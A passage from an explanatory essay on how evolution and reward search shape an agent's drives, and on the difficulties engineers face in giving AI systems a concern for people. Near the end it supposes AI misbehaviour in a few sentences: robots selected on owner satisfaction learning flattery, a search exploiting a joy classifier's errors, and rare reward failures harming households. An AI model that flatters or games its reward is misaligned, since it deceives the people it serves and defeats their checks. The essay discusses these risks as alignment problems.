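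In another experiment by the same group, food appeared in closed boxes, but only in the second half of an agent's life. The best reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so the agents practised on empty ones. This might have looked like play to an observer who saw only the first half of their lives, but it prepared the agents for when the food came.

In 2010 Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis traced such differences to the agent's limitations. If an agent could plan perfectly, no substitute reward would serve it better than fitness itself. A substitute helps an agent that learns slowly or can't look far ahead. A reward chosen for a weak robot may therefore stop helping, or start to mislead it, once the robot becomes a better planner.

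*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) gives a different reason why people care about food for its own sake instead of only about having offspring. Over many generations, evolution has accumulated evidence that food is good for people. No individual could collect that evidence in one lifetime, but the individual knows where today's food is. A built-in liking for food combines the two kinds of information.

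The best reward also need not describe the world accurately. In the simulations of *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, the evolved systems for judging actions tended to contain systematic distortions, which often made behaviour more successful. Which rewards evolve also depends on the environment. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) simulated births and deaths, and found that rewards stopped evolving when food was too plentiful. Scarcer food, or food that moved from time to time, led to smaller rewards for movement.

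These simulations show how a search can discover what to reward, but they largely avoid the grounding problem. Singh and colleagues gave their reward functions two labelled inputs, hungry and thirsty. Recent work uses far more flexible reward functions but still gives them labelled inputs. In *Habitats* (2026), each reward is a short Python program that receives the state before and after an action, the action itself and extra information about the environment. The researchers decide what information each program can read. None of these searches had to find "a person in pain" among the unlabelled numbers of a world model that changes as it learns.

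### What engineers have that evolution lacked

Turner writes that evolution had "a lot of tries" but is "dumb", while engineers will have very few tries at a highly capable AI but can plan ahead. With a small robot in a simulator, engineers can have many tries too. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that this takes a lot of computation because an agent has to train on each candidate reward for a whole lifetime before anybody can judge that reward. If a lifetime takes an hour to simulate, testing 1,000 rewards in each of 100 generations takes 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years on one computer or just over four days on a thousand.

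Engineers can also keep what their agents learn. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that a generation of animals may perform many billions of steps of learning, but what it learned is lost when it dies, and selection then only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. An engineer can copy a trained world model into a thousand robots and attach the same pain readout to each, because the learned concept is in the same place in every copy. This removes the obstacle that kept evolution from wiring a drive to a learned concept, at least until the copies start learning separately.

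Another advantage is that engineers can inspect a network. Byrnes notes that even if a world model and a critic are each a mess of a trillion numbers, the engineer knows where both are in memory, what each one does and how it changes. A reader warned that the labels "world model" and "critic" might mislead, because information about values can leak into the world model and each module may develop some planning ability.

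Engineers can ask people for labels and have large collections of human writing and video. A commenter on Byrnes's critique suggested training a network to predict video of people, then adding a simple classifier for their feelings, which would need only a modest number of labelled examples. Byrnes agreed that such pretraining was standard but thought the difficult problems lay elsewhere. Another commenter observed that GPT-4, a language model, had picked up some ability to reason about morality from human text. However, an AI that can say what a kind person would do may still lack a drive to do it. Byrnes replied that he knew of no method for getting from text or films to a plausible human intrinsic cost.

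Engineers lack a measure of success that nobody has to judge, whereas evolution selects animals by whether they leave descendants. To evolve a robot's concern for people, engineers would have to score how well each robot treated people. If they used its owners' satisfaction, they might select for flattery. If they used a classifier for joy, the search would find the classifier's errors, just as a planner would. Engineers would still have to specify the goal, but in the test that selects the robot's cost rather than in the cost itself.

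Engineers also can't accept rare failures that a species could easily survive, such as a drive that kills one animal in 10,000. Suppose a reward function leads to a disaster in one household in 10,000. A trial in 1,000 households would miss the problem about 90% of the time, and a company that then sold a million robots could expect about 100 disasters. Engineers could run more trials in simulation, but that would help only if the simulated people reacted to the robot much as real people would.

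### If AI develops along other lines

The comparison with the brain matters most for machines that resemble it. Byrnes expects developers to eventually build agents that learn continuously, plan with a world model and take their goals from a separate steering system, much as LeCun proposes. But many AI researchers think large language models could become capable enough without those features. In the Asterisk essay, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone writes that if they are right, Byrnes's model of the brain "doesn't have much to tell us about AI safety".

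The most capable AI systems at the end of 2026 still descend from language models, so this is a serious possibility. Developers shape those systems largely through further training on examples and rewards, without a fixed cost module that has to read the state of a separate world model. Marblestone also cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not show how to steer a superintelligence. That understanding would probably take very large brain-mapping projects and several years, and AI developers may not wait for it.
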